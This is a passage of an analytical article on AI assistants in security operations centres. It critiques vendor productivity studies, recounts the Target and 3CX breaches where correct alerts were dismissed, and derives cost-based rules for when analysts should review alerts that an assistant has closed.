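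The number of alerts per incident could improve in the same way. Bono and colleagues found 22.88% fewer alerts per incident after adoption, which they take to mean that analysts stop attacks earlier. But if an analyst closes an attack as harmless and the software puts later alerts into a new incident, the first incident also ends up with fewer alerts. (None of the four alternative versions of this analysis was statistically significant.)

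The data contain no evidence that this happened at the 378 organisations, and better first decisions would produce the same figures. Telling the two apart would require rechecking a sample of incidents that stayed closed, as a later section on auditing describes.

### How researchers arrived at the time saved

The time savings reported in the Copilot trial are estimates adjusted for accuracy, because many novices without Copilot gave up and guessed, which is quick. Edelman and colleagues modelled how time varied with accuracy among people without Copilot, used this to predict how long those people would have needed to match the Copilot users' accuracy, and compared that prediction with the time the Copilot users actually took. The estimated savings were about 26% for novices and 23% for professionals (22% elsewhere in the same paper).

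The adjustment is sensible, but a team whose analysts currently do the work quickly and less well will not get a quarter of its hours back. The unadjusted saving for novices was about five minutes. Professionals saved time mostly on writing. They finished the incident summary 46% faster, and their 10% saving on scripts was not statistically significant.

People's own estimates of the time they save are much less reliable. The novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average. In another Microsoft trial, on office tasks, Edelman reports that users estimated they had saved 36 minutes, while the experiment measured 12. Some users may have been imagining how long they would have needed to do equally good work alone, but their estimates were still several times too high.

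Productivity surveys rest entirely on respondents' own estimates, which is a reason to discount them. Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, commissioned one from the research firm ViB and presented it at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. According to IT-Online (2026), 250 IT and security professionals answered, and 40% of them already used AI in daily SOC work. Of these users, 72%, or about 72 people, said that it had cut investigation time by at least 25%. The survey had no comparison group.

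Their most common measures of success were faster response, round-the-clock coverage, fewer false positives for analysts to review and faster investigations. None of these would reveal a missed attack, and an assistant that wrongly closed more alerts would score better on at least three of them.

Time savings also differ between genuine and harmless alerts. Bono and colleagues examined 262,718 data loss prevention alerts from 71 organisations, using times from system records. These alerts warn that someone may have broken a rule about handling sensitive data, for example by copying a confidential file to a USB stick. After adoption, analysts classified genuine violations 18% faster, but the estimated change for harmless alerts was under 1%. Bono and colleagues suggest that similar harmless alerts come in batches, so an analyst who has understood one can classify the rest quickly without help.

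If the same holds for attack alerts, the assistant would save little time on most of a triage queue. In a queue where a tenth of the alerts are real and each alert takes equally long, saving 18% of the time on only the real ones reduces the total by less than 2%. This applies to an assistant that helps analysts read alerts, whereas one that closes harmless alerts by itself saves far more time.

Some of the time that analysts save is time they would have spent checking the output. At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues found that analysts trusted the Companion's output more as they shaped its behaviour, and they credit this trust with the gain in productivity. Measurements of time saved don't distinguish between a real gain, where the output was correct, and a case where the output was wrong and analysts skipped checks that might have caught the error.

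### Six questions to ask about a result

A buyer can check any productivity claim by putting these questions to the vendor:

1. Did the assistant give wrong verdicts during the test, and how many? Without any, the study cannot measure overreliance.
2. Did the researchers count missed attacks separately from false alarms? In a queue of 1,000 alerts with ten attacks, a team that goes from 50 false alarms and one miss to 20 false alarms and four misses raises its accuracy from 94.9% to 97.6%.
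3. What happened to the alerts that the assistant or the analyst closed? If nobody rechecked them, the study has no miss rate.
4. Did the researchers assign the tool at random, or did they compare customers who bought it with customers who didn't?
5. Who decided which answers were right? The vendor's experts may have written questions that suit the product, and analysts who judge their own closures will count an accepted error as a success.
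6. Did someone time the work, estimate the saving with a statistical model, or ask people how much time they thought they had saved?

The table applies the questions to the main results.

| Question | Copilot trials (2024) | Live operations (2025) | Cloud Security Alliance (2025) | Prophet Security survey (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | Not recorded | Not recorded | None reported | No test |
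| Misses counted separately | No, since both incidents were attacks | No | One accuracy figure per alert | No |
| Closed alerts | None to close | Counted as correct unless reopened | None reported | Not covered |
| Comparison | Random assignment | Matched non-adopters | Random assignment | None |
| Right answers | Microsoft's experts, with a language model as grader | The customers' own analysts | Experts' model answers | Respondents |
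| Time | Adjusted by a model | System records | Timed | Respondents' estimates |

The trials provide a good answer to the fourth question and the customer data to the sixth, but none of the results provides a good answer to the first three. Vendors could fix this fairly cheaply, since a company that has already recruited 150 analysts and built a test environment can plant a few wrong verdicts in it.

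Vendors also use study results to advertise products that the studies never tested. Microsoft's e-book credits Security Copilot agents with benefits that include 22.88% fewer alerts per incident, and describes these agents as working autonomously. The customer data behind these results, from August 2024 to February 2025, covered organisations that used Copilot, whose features Bono and colleagues describe as summarising incidents, interpreting scripts and suggesting responses. Dropzone AI acknowledges that the Alliance's benchmark used alerts that had already passed triage, but adds that AI agents also "completely automate" triage, a claim for which the benchmark provides no evidence.

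### The case for the vendors

Some of the time savings are real. In the randomized Copilot trial, professionals using the assistant wrote incident summaries in roughly half the time with no loss of accuracy, and most had five or more years of experience. People with Dropzone AI finished their investigations 45% and 61% faster and reached better conclusions. A SOC that uses an assistant to write up confirmed incidents, or to gather evidence on escalated ones, can reasonably expect to save time. This is also less risky than letting the assistant close alerts, because someone has already decided that the incident deserves attention.

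The vendors' strongest argument is about uninvestigated alerts. In Prophet Security's survey, organisations left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. In a Dropzone AI survey covered by ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, the share was 55%. Both figures, like Vectra's 63%, come from companies that sell products meant to fix the problem.

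How good an assistant has to be to improve on this depends on how much the SOC already reads. Let *s* be the share of alerts that analysts read, *h* the share of attacks they recognise in those alerts, and *c* the share of attacks that they confirm when an assistant has flagged them. If the assistant reads everything and analysts open only what it flags, it finds more attacks than the analysts alone when its recall *r* satisfies

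$$r > \frac{s\,h}{c}$$

The phishing trial gives values of about 82% for *h* and 88% for *c*.

| Share of alerts that analysts read now | Recall the assistant needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93% |
| 72% (Prophet Security's survey) | 67% |
| 45% (Dropzone AI's survey) | 42% |

An assistant that catches 60% of attacks would be an improvement for a SOC that reads 45% of its alerts, but worse for one that reads 72%. This comparison somewhat underestimates the share of attacks each SOC already catches, because the alerts it leaves unread probably contain fewer attacks than the ones it reads. It also assumes that analysts have time to open everything the assistant flags, which may not be true if it raises many false alarms.

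None of the productivity studies counted the attacks that an assistant found among alerts the SOC would have left unread. Their analysts either investigated the same incidents with and without the tool or worked through whatever their own SOC received. A vendor could measure this benefit by running its product on a customer's old unread alerts and having analysts investigate the ones it flags.

Buying an assistant doesn't guarantee better coverage, either. In Dropzone AI's survey, British firms had the highest use of AI and investigated the smallest share of their alerts. Brett Candon, a vice president at Dropzone, told ITPro that most of the British firms' tools are chat assistants, which work only when an analyst asks them something. According to him, coverage improves when an agent investigates alerts without waiting for a person. But if nobody has time to read those alerts, nobody will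 have time to check the agent's benign verdicts on them. The evidence that assistants make analysts more accurate comes from alerts that a person investigated.

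## What a missed attack costs and what a false alarm costs

Mistakenly closing an alert about a real attack causes harm only days or weeks later, if at all. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time immediately and may make that analyst slower to believe the next warning. Two cases from before SOCs used language-model assistants, at Target and 3CX, illustrate both kinds of harm. In each, security software raised correct alerts, but people decided they did not matter.

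### Target, 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report for the Senate Commerce Committee, reconstructs the theft from press coverage and security companies' analyses. The intruders apparently got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then put software on the shops' tills that copied card data as customers paid. To get the data out, they installed more malware on one of Target's servers, and each installation triggered an urgent alert from FireEye, Target's malware detection product.

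| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | The intruders enter Target's network |
| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on the server |
| 30 November | The intruders install the malware for sending data out, and FireEye raises its first alerts |
| 2–3 December | The intruders update that malware twice, setting off more alerts, and card data starts to leave |
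| 12 December | The US Department of Justice tells Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |

The first FireEye alerts came two days before any card data left the network. If staff had followed them up, they could have stopped the theft while the stolen data was still inside the company. Instead, the intruders sent out 11 GB over the next two weeks and also took personal details of up to 70 million customers.

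It is less clear why nobody stopped it. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff guess that the security team may have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. In Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, a Target spokeswoman says that the team evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If that is right, the team reached a wrong benign verdict, which is a different failure from leaving an alert unread. Target did not lack people, since it reportedly had at least 300 security staff, according to CRN's *Missed FireEye Alerts Reportedly Warned Of Security Lapse At Target*.

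The same article reports that Target spent $61 million on the breach in one fiscal quarter. That quarter ended about six weeks after the company announced the theft, so the figure leaves out everything Target paid later.

### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes software that lets office workers make phone calls from their computers. A 3CX employee downloaded a tampered trading program, and according to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, intruders used it to reach the systems where the company built its app. 3CX then sent the intruders' malicious code to customers in ordinary updates with a valid 3CX signature.

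The security company SentinelOne (2023) saw a jump in detections of the 3CX app starting on 22 March. Its software blocked the tampered installers and quarantined them by default. TechTarget reported that customers complained on 3CX's forum, where moderators appeared to blame SentinelOne and told them to take the matter up with that company.

Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, said in an interview for CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that security products flagged the app "quite frequently", so the company "didn't take it that seriously". Staff did upload it to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines, and none flagged it. They repeated the check a few days later and got the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), which carries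 a report by The Register. 3CX treated the problem as serious only after the security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 29 March.

The scan was weak evidence because antivirus engines work best on files that resemble known malware, and this was new code inside a trusted app. SentinelOne had flagged the program for what it did when it ran. Repeating the scan added almost nothing, because it was the same test of the same program. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues studied made a similar mistake when they dismissed an alert after a search returned nothing.

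The delay mattered because one component of the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers, according to Huntress (2023), a company that monitors customers' computers. The bad updates appeared on 22 March, so 3CX treated the alerts as an error for most of the seven days before the malware on the first customers' computers would make contact.

The damage was uneven. 3CX claimed 600,000 business customers, but researchers at Kaspersky found that the attackers went on to target only a handful of cryptocurrency firms, according to Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023). MITRE also lists defence companies among the later targets. Most customers therefore lost little more than the time it took to remove the app. At Target, dismissing the alerts led to one of the largest card thefts of the period.

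### What follows a wrong closure

Once an alert is closed, an analyst has little reason to return to it unless something else goes wrong. The closure can also affect how the SOC handles later alerts, because an analyst who gets a similar one may find the old ticket, closed as harmless with a plausible reason, and reuse that reason. An assistant that can read old tickets may do the same, as in the earlier example of a SOC that reopened fewer incidents.

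Tests of assistants can miss this effect. Wei and colleagues switched off memory between alerts when they tested CORTEX so that information from one case could not leak into another. This makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but the error rates exclude mistakes that an assistant copies from its own past verdicts.

A suppression rule makes the mistake more permanent. The rule stops a detector from raising alerts that match some description, such as logins by a certain employee through a certain VPN service. For example, an intruder might log in with that employee's password, and the assistant might attribute the login to travel. If the analyst suppresses these alerts after the third one, the intruder can log in the same way every day without raising an alert, and even a perfect assistant would not see the logins.

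SOCs have a strong incentive to silence detectors. IT-Online reports that 40% of respondents to Prophet Security's survey said their organisations had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because they could not investigate all the alerts. The question combined the two, so the share that disabled rules could be much smaller. These rules were a burden partly because of their false alarms, so false alarms can lead to missed attacks.

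Each of these steps gives the intruder more time. Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's entry and someone noticing it. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, the median is 14 days, up from 11 the year before. According to a summary on longform.social, the median was nine days when the organisation found the intruder itself and 25 days when an outsider told it. Target learned of its intruders from the Department of Justice after 30 days.

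The 16 days between those two medians are not a reliable measure of the delay caused by a missed alert, because the intrusions that outsiders notice first are probably harder to see from inside and might have lasted longer whatever the SOC did. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the median largely to long intrusions, often through edge devices (equipment such as firewalls, at the boundary of a network) that lack the usual logging. If no detector raised an alert, an assistant had nothing to close wrongly.

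IBM's annual breach study gives a much longer period. Organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 more to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Part of the gap arises because IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median, and a single three-year intrusion raises a mean considerably but hardly moves a median. The two also study different organisations. A SOC can better estimate how long its own missed attacks last from its past incidents than from either the 14-day or the 183-day figure.

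### Several alerts closed for one reason

A single miss is often harmless because one attack usually sets off several alerts. If an assistant misses 10% of attack alerts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses all three alerts from one attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

Mistakes about the same attack are unlikely to be independent. If an intruder has taken over an administrator's account, every alert will describe an administrator doing things administrators do. If the inventory wrongly lists a server as a test machine, the assistant can explain away whatever happens on it. Let *c* be the share of attacks for which such a reason closes every alert, and *e* the chance that the assistant closes any one alert from another attack through an unrelated mistake. For an attack with *n* alerts,

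$$P(\text{all closed}) = c + (1-c)\,e^{n}$$

The table applies this to three assistants that each miss 10% of attack alerts.

| Share of attacks with a shared reason (*c*) | Attacks lost if each raises 1 alert | 3 alerts | 10 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% | almost none |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Extra alerts for an attack help only against unrelated mistakes, and those after the third add almost nothing. The per-alert miss rate is the same in all three rows, so a SOC can't use it to determine which row applies. That requires grouping the alerts by attack, as Canale did in the simulation where a model left 12 of 39 detected attacks with no open alert.

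Asking the assistant again helps little if whatever caused its first mistake also affects its second answer. In one of Canale's repeat runs, the model gave the same verdict on every alert. A different analyst on the next shift might bring different habits, although people can also repeat a mistake for the same reason. Target's team received warnings about the same server from two separate products over five days and did not act on any of them in time.

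The same problem can extend beyond one organisation. 3CX's forum moderators gave the same wrong answer to all the customers who asked them. A vendor's assistant serving thousands of SOCs could likewise wrongly close alerts about the same attack in all of them. Aaron Bugal, a security executive at Sophos, told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in its managed service, which has more than 60,000 customers. Sophos uses several systems in sequence and sends unfamiliar cases to senior analysts. Using several systems reduces the risk if they look at different evidence, but models reading the same misleading inventory record would probably agree.

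### Why the average breach is the wrong price

The figure that most often appears in discussions of missed attacks is the average cost of a breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives it as $4.99 million, up 12% in a year. (The $6 million in the same material is a different average. In its press release, IBM (2026) gives it as the cost of breaches in which the attackers used AI.)

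A SOC that uses IBM's average breach cost of $4.99 million as the cost of one wrongly closed alert will overstate it, probably by a lot. The average comes from 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026), and most missed alerts probably do not lead to a breach. A phishing email that the assistant cleared may sit unopened, a stolen password may no longer work, or a later alert may expose the intruder. The expected cost of a miss therefore depends on how often misses lead to breaches that a correct verdict would have prevented.

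| Share of misses that become a preventable breach | Expected cost of one miss |
|---|---|
| 5% | about $250,000 |
| 1% | about $50,000 |
| 0.1% | about $5,000 |

IBM's data can't narrow this range because the study starts from breaches rather than alerts. The share also differs by alert type. A wrong verdict on a scan of a public web server rarely leads to a breach, while a wrong verdict on malware that is collecting files for removal, as at Target, may miss the last chance to stop the theft.

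Even if an analyst catches an intruder on the first day, the organisation still has to pay to reset passwords, rebuild machines and find out what the intruder touched. The cost of missing the attack is only what the organisation pays beyond that because it found the intruder later. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of what delay adds. Breaches that lasted longer than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, $1.33 million more than shorter ones. But large and complicated breaches take longer to resolve and would cost more even if they were resolved quickly, so delay probably accounts for only part of the difference.

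Breach costs also vary widely around the average. In a single quarter, Target spent about twelve times IBM's average. A small company's breach may cost far less than the average and still put it out of business. SecureWorld reports that detection, escalation and lost business make up about 63% of the average, and lost business in particular depends on what the organisation sells and to whom.

IBM also attributes savings of $1.93 million to extensive use of AI and automation. This does not show that an assistant reduces the cost of a missed attack, because organisations that automate may differ in other ways, as Copilot's adopters may have. The sample also contains only breaches that someone discovered, so it would leave out an intrusion that nobody found because an assistant had closed every alert from it.

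### Hours spent on false alarms

The time lost to a false alarm is easier to measure than the harm from a missed attack, though published times per alert differ enormously. IT-Online reports that investigations averaged about 75 minutes in Prophet Security's survey. Vectra's figures, taken literally, work out to about eight seconds per alert.

The 75 minutes cannot apply to every alert. About three-quarters of Prophet Security's respondents received more than 50 alerts a day, and they investigated 72% on average. At 75 minutes each, investigating 72% of 50 alerts would take 45 hours a day, or nearly six analysts working full shifts. More than a quarter of respondents received over 500 alerts a day, which would take at least 56 analysts. Respondents were probably thinking of full investigations, which begin after someone has decided that an alert deserves one.

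In the worked example, an assistant produced 200 false alarms from 10,000 alerts. The time they take depends mostly on the kind of alert.

| Time per false alarm | Where the figure comes from | Analyst hours for 200 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Reported emails in the phishing trial | 7 |
| 21 minutes | One analyst's median ticket at the university SOC | 70 |
| 75 minutes | Prophet Security's survey | 250 |

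At the 2,992 alerts a day in Vectra's survey, 10,000 alerts arrive in a little over three days. The workload in the last row would then occupy about nine full-time analysts with harmless activity. The assistant's time hardly matters by comparison, since the systems Wei and colleagues tested took between 28 seconds and two and a half minutes per alert.

A SOC with spare analysts loses only their pay for these hours, but one that already leaves alerts unread will leave more unread, and some of those may be attacks. Each lost hour therefore does more harm in an overloaded SOC, which is also the kind most likely to buy an assistant.

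### Stopping a system that works

An analyst who thinks an alert is real may isolate the machine, cutting it off from the network, or block a program from running. If the alert was false, the organisation has caused its own outage.

The 3CX case gives an idea of the harm a false alarm can do, although its alerts were true. *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) describes a customer who complained that the company's security software had "demolished" a call centre by blocking the 3CX app. The centre could not make or receive customer calls for a day. Palo Alto Networks' own researchers needed almost a day to work out what the software had detected.

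Some customers overrode the block. Palo Alto Networks writes that these customers "learned painful lessons" but does not describe any, and the account is marketing for the product that did the blocking. Since the attackers pursued so few victims, many of these customers may have lost nothing. That doesn't make overriding the block a good decision, because they could not have known whether they were targets.

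Huntress was more cautious and decided not to isolate machines automatically even after it knew that the app was malicious, because this could have cut off customers' phones. It monitored about 8,000 machines running 3CX software and sent 2,783 incident reports about infected copies. If a company hesitates to isolate machines over a confirmed attack, it has even less reason to let an assistant do so on an unconfirmed verdict. In the worked example, automatic isolation would cut off eleven harmless machines for every compromised one.

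Smaller measures do less harm when the verdict is wrong. Bugal mentions stopping a suspicious process from spreading to other systems, or preventing a user from opening further sessions, while analysts continue to investigate. Either is easy to undo if the activity turns out to be legitimate.

### Lost trust

False alarms can also lead people to dismiss a correct warning later, as Axelsson feared. Galea's explanation is consistent with this. Security products had flagged the 3CX app before, presumably in error, so the company gave little weight to the warnings that were right. His account is one executive's recollection, and it is more comfortable to blame past false alarms than to admit checking the warnings poorly.

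It is reasonable to take a warning somewhat less seriously after earlier ones proved false. If ten earlier warnings about a program were all false, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for short records, gives the eleventh a one in twelve chance of being real. It is a mistake to treat that chance as zero. 3CX's app had 12 million users, according to MITRE, so even a much smaller chance that it was infected would have justified more than a free online scan.

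When only 8% of an assistant's malicious verdicts are right, analysts get used to rejecting them. In the phishing trial, where 80% of these verdicts were right, analysts confirmed 88% of the phishing emails that the agent had flagged. If months of false alarms lowered that share to 78% in the worked example, analysts would reject 1.8 more of the 18 correct malicious verdicts in every 10,000 alerts. That is nearly as many attacks as the assistant misses by itself. Because the assistant judged these alerts correctly, the closures would be recorded as analyst errors, even though its false alarms had led to them.

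## Turning the costs into a rule for closing alerts

A SOC that lets an assistant close alerts has to decide which of those closures an analyst should check. One check takes a few minutes and almost always finds nothing, but once in a while it prevents a large loss. Comparing the two requires five quantities for an alert that the assistant has judged benign:

- *p* is the chance that the alert is a real attack after all.
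- *r* is the chance that an analyst who reviews it recognises the attack. (Earlier sections used *r* for the assistant's recall.)
- *q* is the chance that nothing else, such as a later alert or a call from a customer, would expose the attack in time.
- *L* is the loss if nothing does.
- *c* is the cost of one review.

If nobody reviews the closure, the expected loss is *p* × *q* × *L*. If an analyst reviews it, the SOC pays *c*, and the attack still gets through when the analyst fails to recognise it. Review is cheaper when

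$$c + p(1-r)\,qL < p\,qL, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p\,r\,q\,L > c$$

The use of costs to decide how to handle alerts predates language models. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) used expected cost to choose how to operate a detector. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues) separated the damage an attack does from the cost of running the detector and the cost of responding to its alarms.

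### A worked example

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks and that the assistant closes 9,800 of the alerts. Suppose also that a review takes 15 minutes and costs $15, *q* is 0.1 and *L* is $1 million, so a missed attack costs $100,000 on average. The two miss rates, 40.4% for Direct-Prompt and 3.1% for AIDA, come from ALERT-BENCH. The values of *r*, 0.83 for analysts who judged alone and 0.54 for those who saw the agent's verdict, come from the phishing trial.

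Reviewing all 9,800 closures costs $147,000.

| Assistant's miss rate | Attacks closed | How reviewers work | Loss prevented | After paying for reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.4% | 8.1 | Unaided (*r* = 0.83) | $671,000 | $524,000 gain |
| 40.4% | 8.1 | Seeing the verdict (*r* = 0.54) | $436,000 | $289,000 gain |
| 3.1% | 0.6 | Unaided (*r* = 0.83) | $51,000 | $96,000 loss |

If reviewers don't see the assistant's verdict, checking every alert is worthwhile once the assistant misses more than about 9% of attacks. The threshold rises to about 14% if they do see it.

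Switching to a better assistant also costs much less than adding more review. Replacing the first assistant with the second would prevent about $746,000 in losses and, at the costs per alert that Tsegai and colleagues measured, add less than $1,000 to the bill for 10,000 alerts. That assumes AIDA's 3.1% would hold on the SOC's own alerts, which is doubtful because the benchmark was so easy.

A SOC also can't copy *p* from a published test, because *p* depends on the share of alerts that are attacks. In the test of AIDA, 18% of alerts were attacks, and 99.3% of the alerts AIDA dismissed were benign, which gives a *p* of about 0.7%. At that *p*, each review would be worth about $580, and the SOC should review everything. With 20 attacks in 10,000 alerts, *p* for AIDA's closures is about one in 16,000, and a review is worth about $5.

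### Which input decides the result

The inputs multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the value of a review. Some of the assumed inputs could be further from their true values than others.

The base rate probably varies most. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) examined 74,909 alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications company, whose analysts had labelled half of them as threats. At a government health agency, the share was 66%. The table lists the base rate with the ranges from earlier sections and values an analyst's time at $60 an hour.

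| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's catch rate (*r*) | 0.54 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Assistant's miss rate | 3.1% | 70.2% | 23 |
| Cost of a review (*c*) | $2 | $75 | 38 |
| Expected cost of a miss (*q* × *L*) | $5,000 | $250,000 | 50 |
| Base rate | 0.2% | 50% | 250 |

If 2 in 10,000 alerts were attacks instead of 20, reviewing every closure would cost more than the $67,000 in losses it would prevent, even for the assistant that misses 40.4% of attacks. If 100 were attacks, reviewing every closure would prevent $257,000 in losses for the assistant that misses 3.1%, more than the review would cost.

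The base rate and *L* have to refer to the same kind of attack. A SOC that labels half its alerts as threats is probably counting scans and attempts that its firewall blocked, and missing one of those doesn't cost $100,000. If it multiplied its 50% base rate by $100,000, the rule would require reviewing every alert, however good the assistant was. It should either count only attacks that could do serious damage or use a much lower *L*.

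### When *q* and *L* are guesses

The SOC only needs to know whether the expected cost of a miss is high enough to justify a review. It doesn't need precise values for *q* and *L*, which helps because nobody can measure them well, and critics can fairly say that the calculation depends on invented numbers.

| Assistant's miss rate | Unaided reviewers | Reviewers who see the verdict |
|---|---|---|
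| 40.4% | $22,000 | $34,000 |
| 10% | $89,000 | $136,000 |
| 3.1% | $286,000 | $439,000 |

Earlier estimates of the expected cost of a miss ran from about $5,000 to $250,000. For an assistant that misses 3.1% of attacks, that whole range is below the break-even point, so reviewing every closure would cost more than it saves. For one that misses 40.4%, the break-even point falls within the range, so a better estimate is worth some effort.

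A SOC can also check its guesses against what it loses in a year. At the 2,992 alerts a day in Vectra's survey, the worked example implies about 880 missed attacks a year for the assistant that misses 40.4%, and at $100,000 each they would cost $88 million. Few organisations lose anything like that, so for a SOC of that size at least one of the assumed figures must be too high. Even if it suffered one breach of IBM's average size every year, all of them from wrongly closed alerts, a miss would cost about $5,700, which is too little to justify reviewing everything. The example makes more sense for a SOC that receives 10,000 alerts in a year. (A few years of records may not include a rare, very large breach, so this check can make *L* look too low.)

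The worked example also assumes that each missed alert belongs to a different attack. Suppose the eight alerts came from two attacks with four alerts each. Unaided reviewers would almost certainly recognise at least one alert from each attack, but would prevent only about $200,000 in losses instead of $671,000. Full review would then barely pay for itself. It would also be largely redundant, because reviewing an attack's other three alerts adds nothing once an analyst has recognised one.

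### What published models assume about unequal costs

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, recommend escalating an alert when its estimated chance of being an attack reaches

$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 9.1%. They tested this on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic, with two conventional classifiers. For one of these, a random forest, the usual 50% cut-off missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. The lower cut-off, applied to corrected probabilities, missed 77 and raised 18,007. Counting each miss as ten false alarms, the total cost fell to about a fifteenth.

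Chowdhury and Tanvir present this as the effect of showing analysts better trust signals, but no analyst took part, and each "interface" in the simulation is a different cut-off. They also argue that uncorrected confidence scores lead analysts to miss more, and they simulate this by raising the cut-off to 70%. The random forest result barely supports this, since misses rose only from 27,400 to 27,509 and the total cost fell slightly.

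The ten-to-one ratio is an assumption, and the cut-off depends entirely on it.

| Source of the ratio | Cost of a miss compared with the cheaper action | Lowest chance of an attack worth acting on |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in the phishing trial | 4 false alarms | 20% |
| Chowdhury and Tanvir | 10 false alarms | 9.1% |
| Worked example, unaided reviewers | about 6,700 reviews | 0.018% |

Chowdhury and Tanvir also tried ratios from 5:1 to 20:1, which give cut-offs between about 17% and 5%. At any of these cut-offs, the SOC in the worked example would review almost none of its closures, because only about one in 1,200 is an attack. A ratio of 10:1 makes sense if a false alarm is expensive, for example because the SOC isolates the machine. But if a false alarm costs only a $15 review, the same ratio implies that a missed attack costs $150, which is far too low.

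### Reviewers make mistakes too

The rule *p* × *r* × *q* × *L* > *c* leaves out the harmless alerts that reviewers wrongly escalate. In the phishing trial, these were 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared when analysts judged alone, and 14% when they saw its verdict. If *w* is the share of harmless closures that the reviewer escalates and *k* is the cost of investigating one, the rule becomes

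$$p\,r\,q\,L > c + (1-p)\,w\,k$$

At the trial's rates, unaided reviewers would escalate about 3,400 of the harmless closures in the worked example, and reviewers who saw the verdict about 1,400. If each escalation takes 75 minutes and costs $75, the gains from full review for the assistant that misses 40.4% shrink considerably:

| | Reviews only | Including false escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewers | $524,000 | $267,000 |
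| Reviewers who see the verdict | $289,000 | $187,000 |

If a miss cost less than about $66,000, showing reviewers the verdict would be cheaper, because avoiding false alarms would save more than the extra misses would cost.

Analysts would probably not escalate 35% of a queue in which one alert in 1,200 is an attack. They would become more selective and catch fewer than 83% of the attacks. A SOC that uses 0.83 for *r* without allowing for the false escalations that came with that catch rate will overestimate the value of review.

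*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for checking figures that software has read from documents. The rule allows for some chance that a figure is still wrong after a person has checked it. If the software's figure is less likely to be wrong than the reviewed one, review makes the result worse, even when it is free. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, likewise prove that passing a set of cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases.

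Accuracy weights a missed attack and a wasted investigation equally, so review can lower a SOC's accuracy and still save it money. If accuracy were the only standard, nobody should review an assistant's closures, because even the assistant that misses 40.4% of attacks is right about 99.9% of the alerts it closes, and no analyst can match that in 15 minutes an alert.

### When there aren't enough hours

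Reviewing 9,800 closures takes 2,450 hours, which few SOCs can spare. In an overloaded SOC, each review costs more than the $15 in pay.

The available hours should go to the closures where a review prevents the largest expected loss. Yu and colleagues prove that this is the best use of a fixed number of reviews, and that each additional review then prevents no more expected loss than the one before. They tested their method on days when a river might become too warm for salmon, but the proof doesn't depend on the subject. The invented figures below divide the worked example's closures into three groups, for the assistant that misses 40.4%. The total is still about eight missed attacks, at an average cost of $100,000 each.

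| Closures | Number | Missed attacks | Expected cost of a miss | Hours to review all | Loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts and critical servers | 400 | 1.5 | $400,000 | 100 | $1,245 |
| Ordinary accounts and laptops | 3,400 | 4.5 | $44,000 | 850 | $48 |
| Scans of public web servers | 6,000 | 2 | $1,000 | 1,500 | $0.28 |

The first 100 hours of review provide about three-quarters of the benefit. The last 1,500 hours cost $90,000 and prevent less than $2,000 in losses, so the SOC shouldn't spend them even if it has the staff. Ranking also changes the result for the better assistant. If that assistant missed 0.6 attacks, spread across the groups in the same way, reviewing everything would lose money, but reviewing the first group would still prevent about $96 in losses per $15 review.

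The ranking should depend on the expected benefit of reviewing an alert as well as how suspicious it looks. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked 720 language-model answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them wrong, for a reviewer who could check only a fifth. Ranking by the chance of error and ranking by the expected benefit of checking gave the reviewer almost the same number of wrong answers. But the available evidence could correct about 43 of those errors when answers were ranked by chance of error, and about 102 when they were ranked by expected benefit. The team assigned the correctability scores itself, so the result shows how much the ranking can matter but does not predict the gain in a SOC. The equivalent in triage is an alert from a machine that keeps no logs. It may be very suspicious, but with no evidence to examine, *r* is close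 to zero and the review is wasted.

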